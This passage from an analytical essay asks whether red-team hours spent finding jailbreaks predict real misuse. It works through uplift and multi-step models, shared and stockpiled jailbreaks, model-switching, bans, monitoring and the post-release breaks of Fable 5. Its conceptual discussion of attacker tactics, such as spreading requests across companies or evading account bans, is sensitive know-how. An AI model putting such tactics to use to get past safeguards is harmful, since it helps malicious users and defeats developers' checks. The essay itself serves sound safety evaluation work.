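| Number of useful requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model |
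| Chance of success with no model | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| How long people persist | Expert judgement |
| Damage from each success | Expert judgement |

Red-teaming can't show how long malicious people persist, because testers stop for other reasons, such as a deadline or a prize that no longer seems worth the work. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for example, that attempts are independent and that the AI model helps people only by saving them time. They accept that some of the assumptions are false, without saying which. They respond by making every estimate cautious, although they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

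They also point out that extreme results can be interpreted without an elaborate model. If jailbreaking takes more time than the AI's help would save, a sensible attacker won't bother. The uplift model matters for the results in between, where its output depends most on the experts' guesses.

### Projects with many steps

Sharma and colleagues connect red-teaming to harm in a different way. As the first section explained, a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps gives a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Their full model is less reassuring because a step can also work with a partial answer. It assumes that a step works 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, and 50% of the time with an answer half as detailed. If the attacker gets the fully detailed answer 60% of the time and the half-detailed one otherwise, each step works 77% of the time.

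A ten-step project then succeeds about 7.3% of the time, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model, so the safeguards cut the chance of success about eightfold. With the same averages, they cut it about 36,000-fold for a 50-step project. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold from simulated projects. This is larger than the 36,000-fold figure because a few lucky attackers raise the average chance of success.

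Assuming that steps are independent can change the ten-step result a great deal. The table keeps the average at 60% and varies only the correlation between answers.

| How the answers go together | Chance that all ten are detailed | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a separate 60% chance | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Six steps always give a detailed answer and four never do | 0% | 4.6% |
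| 60% of attackers get detailed answers at every step, and the rest at none | 60% | 36% |

The bounty partly supports the second row, because its questions varied so much in difficulty that a person who needed the answer to the hardest one would probably have failed, even if they had obtained answers to the others.

The third row covers the case where some attackers have a universal jailbreak. Such a method works at nearly every step or at hardly any, so the steps are far from independent. Treating them as independent was reasonable for a bounty in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the resulting estimate leaves out the danger that the bounty was set up to find. Sharma and colleagues also note that a real novice could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions, which would raise all three figures.

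### Sharing and reuse

If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find, the effort averages six minutes per person. In the dinghy example, sharing would cut the time needed to get past the safeguards from two months to almost nothing, and the uplift would return to nearly nine boats a year.

Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having the red team keep working after launch. Testers search social media and black markets, and get as much money to buy jailbreaks as a novice would have. The developer also buys any jailbreak that a novice could afford. The safety case therefore relies on a running estimate of effort, which could fall sharply in a day if someone posted a good method.

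An effort figure from before launch can at most suggest how much work the first person to find a universal jailbreak will need. How soon someone finds one also depends on how many people are looking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes Claude Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break it, they would put in 2,000 hours, about twice the roughly 1,000 hours spent in the model's external bug bounty.

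In a fuller version of its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a method no points for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, and full points once it is public. Publishing a method can therefore raise its rating sharply, even if the method and the model stay the same.

Old methods can also work on new models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that refused every plain harmful request it was sent. A jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the new one. It took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time and succeeded on every request. Two other attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded on 99.6% of requests. A tester who timed only those two would have reported a minimum of 45 minutes, three times as long as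 an attacker who found the shared jailbreak would have needed.

DeepSeek could have blocked the public jailbreak on its own service, where the researchers ran their tests, but it can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A published method may stay useful against those copies for as long as anyone wants to use them.

### Switching to another model

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could try others. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much models can differ. Its script found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models, but found them for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each.

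If three models can all help with a project, and breaking them takes 100 hours, 20 hours and 15 minutes, an informed attacker needs only 15 minutes. Raising the 100 hours to 1,000 would make no difference. Stronger safeguards on the best model matter only for help that the models that are easier to break can't give, but the best model may give far better help that is hard to find elsewhere.

Attackers don't always know which model is weakest, and searching for it carries some risk. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes attackers as racing to find a vulnerable model before they give up or security staff notice them. But someone who sends 20 suspicious requests to each of five companies may not stand out to any of them unless the companies share information.

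Switching also complicates the uplift model's baseline. Clymer and colleagues measure uplift against a world in which the developer's model has not been deployed. Suppose a rival's weakly guarded model already lets the novices build nine boats a year. Deploying the developer's model without safeguards would raise the total only to 11, an uplift of two. Two companies with equally poor safeguards could each correctly argue that its model adds almost nothing because the other's is available, even though the two models together would account for most of the boats.

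### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker with a good jailbreak may prefer not to use it yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* weighs the chance that a method will stop working against the growing usefulness of new models. It assumes that the chance the method still works halves every *h* months, and that the method's value rises by its original amount every time model capability doubles, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting *w* months, compared with using the method now, is then

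value = (1 + *w*/*τ*) × 2^(−*w*/*h*)

and this is highest when *w* = *h*/0.69 − *τ*, or at zero if that is negative.

The post takes *τ* to be 4.3 months, based on the evaluation group METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. With that value, waiting makes sense only if the half-life exceeds about three months. If the half-life is a year, the best wait is about 13 months. The method would then have a 47% chance of still working and would be worth four times as much, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. METR's estimate had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026, which makes waiting slightly more attractive.

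Nobody has measured the half-life of a jailbreak well. The DeepSeek case suggests that it can be long when a developer leaves known weaknesses in place, but a count from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, suggests that it can also be short. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the 11 were among the 91, an attacker who saved one of the 91 for Fable 5 had about a one-in-eight chance that it would still work. Waiting would have been worthwhile only if Fable 5 was at least eight times as useful to the attacker as Opus 4.8.

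The waiting model fits a patient criminal who wants profit better than it fits someone with a grievance and a planned date. It also assumes that the attacker must choose one moment to use the method, though a careful group could use it sparingly now and still have it later. If some attackers are waiting, a lack of public jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model is safe. This problem affects red-team hours less, because professional testers are paid to reveal what they find, but a bounty participant could still withhold a method they think is worth more than the prize.

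### Bans, monitoring and quick fixes

Real attackers face obstacles that most tests leave out. Suppose a search takes 400 blocked attempts and 40 hours, the developer bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, and each new account takes three hours to obtain. The attacker would use up 20 accounts, which would bring the total to about 100 hours.

Clymer and colleagues would measure how much effort a ban adds for an attacker by having a separate red team try to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. Experts would then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't try. An attacker might avoid bans by developing a jailbreak on a model they run themselves, though it might not work on the developer's model.

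Monitoring is most useful against long projects. If each harmful request has an independent 2% chance of leading to an investigation, someone who sends ten has an 18% chance of being investigated, and someone who sends 200 has a 98% chance. A universal jailbreak may therefore not be worth the effort even if it works every time. As in the many-step model, the independence assumption may fail, because a monitor that misses a method once may miss it every time.

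Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and says the requirement caused real problems with customers. Thirty days would cover all of a two-week attempt but only a sixth of a six-month one.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly limits how much an attacker can get from each one. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours using newly detected jailbreaks, and experts judge that a novice can benefit from only three answers a day. At that rate, a novice with 200 questions would need 67 days. They would need 67 jailbreaks if each lasted one day, but only three if each lasted a month.

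This argument works only for problems that arise along the way, such as a plank that splits. An attacker who can list questions in advance could ask them all on the first day and save the answers.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a case in which a universal jailbreak appears and the developer can't fix it. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because long projects take time. The developer in their safety case allows itself one month to respond, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and accept that it would be too slow for harms that take only days.

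Fixes can be slower in practice. By 30 June 2026, 18 days after the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass found by Amazon's researchers more than 99% of the time. The model was offline throughout, so this doesn't show how fast the company could fix a live product. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

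Later changes can also make a filter narrower. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then rewrote its rules over several weeks to let more harmless questions through. The company still requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but any hours testers spent on the biology safeguards before launch measure the resistance of the broader version.

### What a novice gets from a jailbreak

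A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model's answers worse, but the evidence suggests that the most complete jailbreaks reduce the model's ability only slightly. Struppek and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 also barely reduced the model's ability when blocking was switched off.

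Jailbreaks that get past a strong classifier may do more damage to the quality of the model's answers, as the padded answers in Anthropic's first bounty suggest. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, some unfamiliar jailbreaks also seemed to make the model's answers less sensible. The researchers suspect this made the answers easier for the output classifier to catch.

Even a small loss of reliability matters over a long project. If the chance that each step works falls from 95% to 90%, the chance of completing ten steps falls from 60% to 35%. Time to break doesn't measure this loss, so two jailbreaks that each took six hours to find may differ greatly in what they let someone do.

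Novices also have trouble telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose again that 60% of answers are detailed and correct. Someone who can recognise a bad answer and ask once more gets a good one 84% of the time, if the second try is independent of the first. Their chance of getting all ten answers rises from 0.6% to about 17%, a nearly 30-fold increase. A novice who can't tell the difference doesn't know when to ask again, so their chance stays at 0.6%.

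Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak a lower score when many of its outputs are wrong and an expert has to choose among them. Clymer and colleagues list three ways for a red-team exercise to deal with this problem.

| What testers know about their answers | Effect on measured effort |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance, with a heavy penalty for each wrong submission | Closest to a real novice's |
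| Nothing in advance, with free resubmissions every five minutes | Lower |
| What a correct answer contains, with free resubmissions | Lowest |

They choose the second, which is similar to the feedback in Anthropic's first bounty. With this approach, testers who repeat the exercise may already know some of the answers, a problem that only the third approach deals with directly. A developer could estimate how much judgement matters by giving similar testers the first and second sets of rules and comparing their times.

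A defence that takes the same number of red-team hours to break may provide less protection in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker can often run a piece of code to see whether it works, while a mistake in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to discover and leave no clue about which step was wrong.

### Breaks after release

The best test of an effort figure would compare it with what happened after release. Claude Fable 5 comes closest to allowing this comparison, because Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak, and outsiders began reporting jailbreaks as soon as the model came out on 9 June 2026.

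How well the figure held up depends on what counts as a break. Hall's 11 known jailbreaks worked on the first day, although they may all have been narrow. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, soon claimed to have bypassed the safeguards too. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak. By 12 June the US government knew about the Amazon researchers' bypass, which led to the suspension.

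The title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) is accurate if a narrow bypass counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic was also accurate when it wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. In one case from the Amazon report, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass came quickly, but it gave attackers little that they couldn't already get.

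The three weeks without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence than they seem, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about three days before the suspension. Malicious outsiders had hardly any time to find one, so the result doesn't show whether they would have found one with longer access.

Anthropic's forecast was also hard to get wrong. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and, probably, universal ones eventually, so only an early universal jailbreak would have contradicted it. A forecast that outsiders would need at least 5,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak, or that none would succeed within 60 days of public access, could have failed and would have been more informative.

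Anthropic's tests of its first classifiers allow a rough check. The invitation-only bounty implied at most one universal jailbreak per 1,080 hours, or an average of at most 3.4 in the 3,700 hours of the later public challenge. Participants found one, which fits the forecast, but zero, two or three would have fitted just as well. The two tests also used different classifiers, and both involved people who had agreed to share their methods with Anthropic.

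In July 2026, days after FAR.AI's test, a researcher claimed to have one jailbreak that worked on all the flagship models, including the two for which FAR.AI had found none. The claim still needs confirmation from a developer or a testing institute. If true, it would be consistent with FAR.AI's result, which covered only static attacks from one pool. But it would show that finding no jailbreak in that pool poorly predicted what one determined person could do within days.

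Cases of real misuse would be more relevant still. Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone attackers have used models to plan shootings and bombings, that terrorist groups have used them in combat and daily operations, and that states have used them for cyberattacks. They don't say whether these users faced any safeguards or how long they spent getting past them, so the cases can't be compared with red-team hours.

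### Data that would test the prediction

Before releasing each model, developers could publish a forecast stating the field, the pass mark, the hours testers spent and the time the developers expect outsiders to need. An independent institute would then record how many days of public access passed before someone produced a universal jailbreak that met the same pass mark. Recording only whether a break occurred would be of little use, since Davies's team at AISI has broken every model it has tested.

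The comparison would need a fair number of models, because with only ten, a rank correlation below about 0.65 between expert hours and days to a break could easily be due to chance. With 20 models, that threshold falls to about 0.45. Models that nobody has broken should stay in the analysis as censored results, because leaving them out would remove the strongest safeguards. The institute would also need to estimate how many people were trying to break each model, because a popular model could look weak only because more people attacked it.

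Companies may already have data on patience, the input the uplift model most lacks. They could use their logs to measure how many blocked requests people send before they stop, and how many people return with a new account. The logs would mix malicious people with curious ones. They would also miss anyone who switched to another company, so several companies would have to pool their records, which they could do without publishing any prompts.

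When a company or the police uncover a serious case of misuse, their report could state how many days the attacker spent, how many accounts they lost, and whether they invented, copied or bought their method. Investigators are more likely to catch careless people, so these figures would probably describe the less capable attackers. They would still show whether most attackers search for a jailbreak themselves. If nearly all of them copy one, the hours experts need to find a jailbreak will predict when misuse starts, but how far it spreads will depend more on how quickly developers find and block shared methods.
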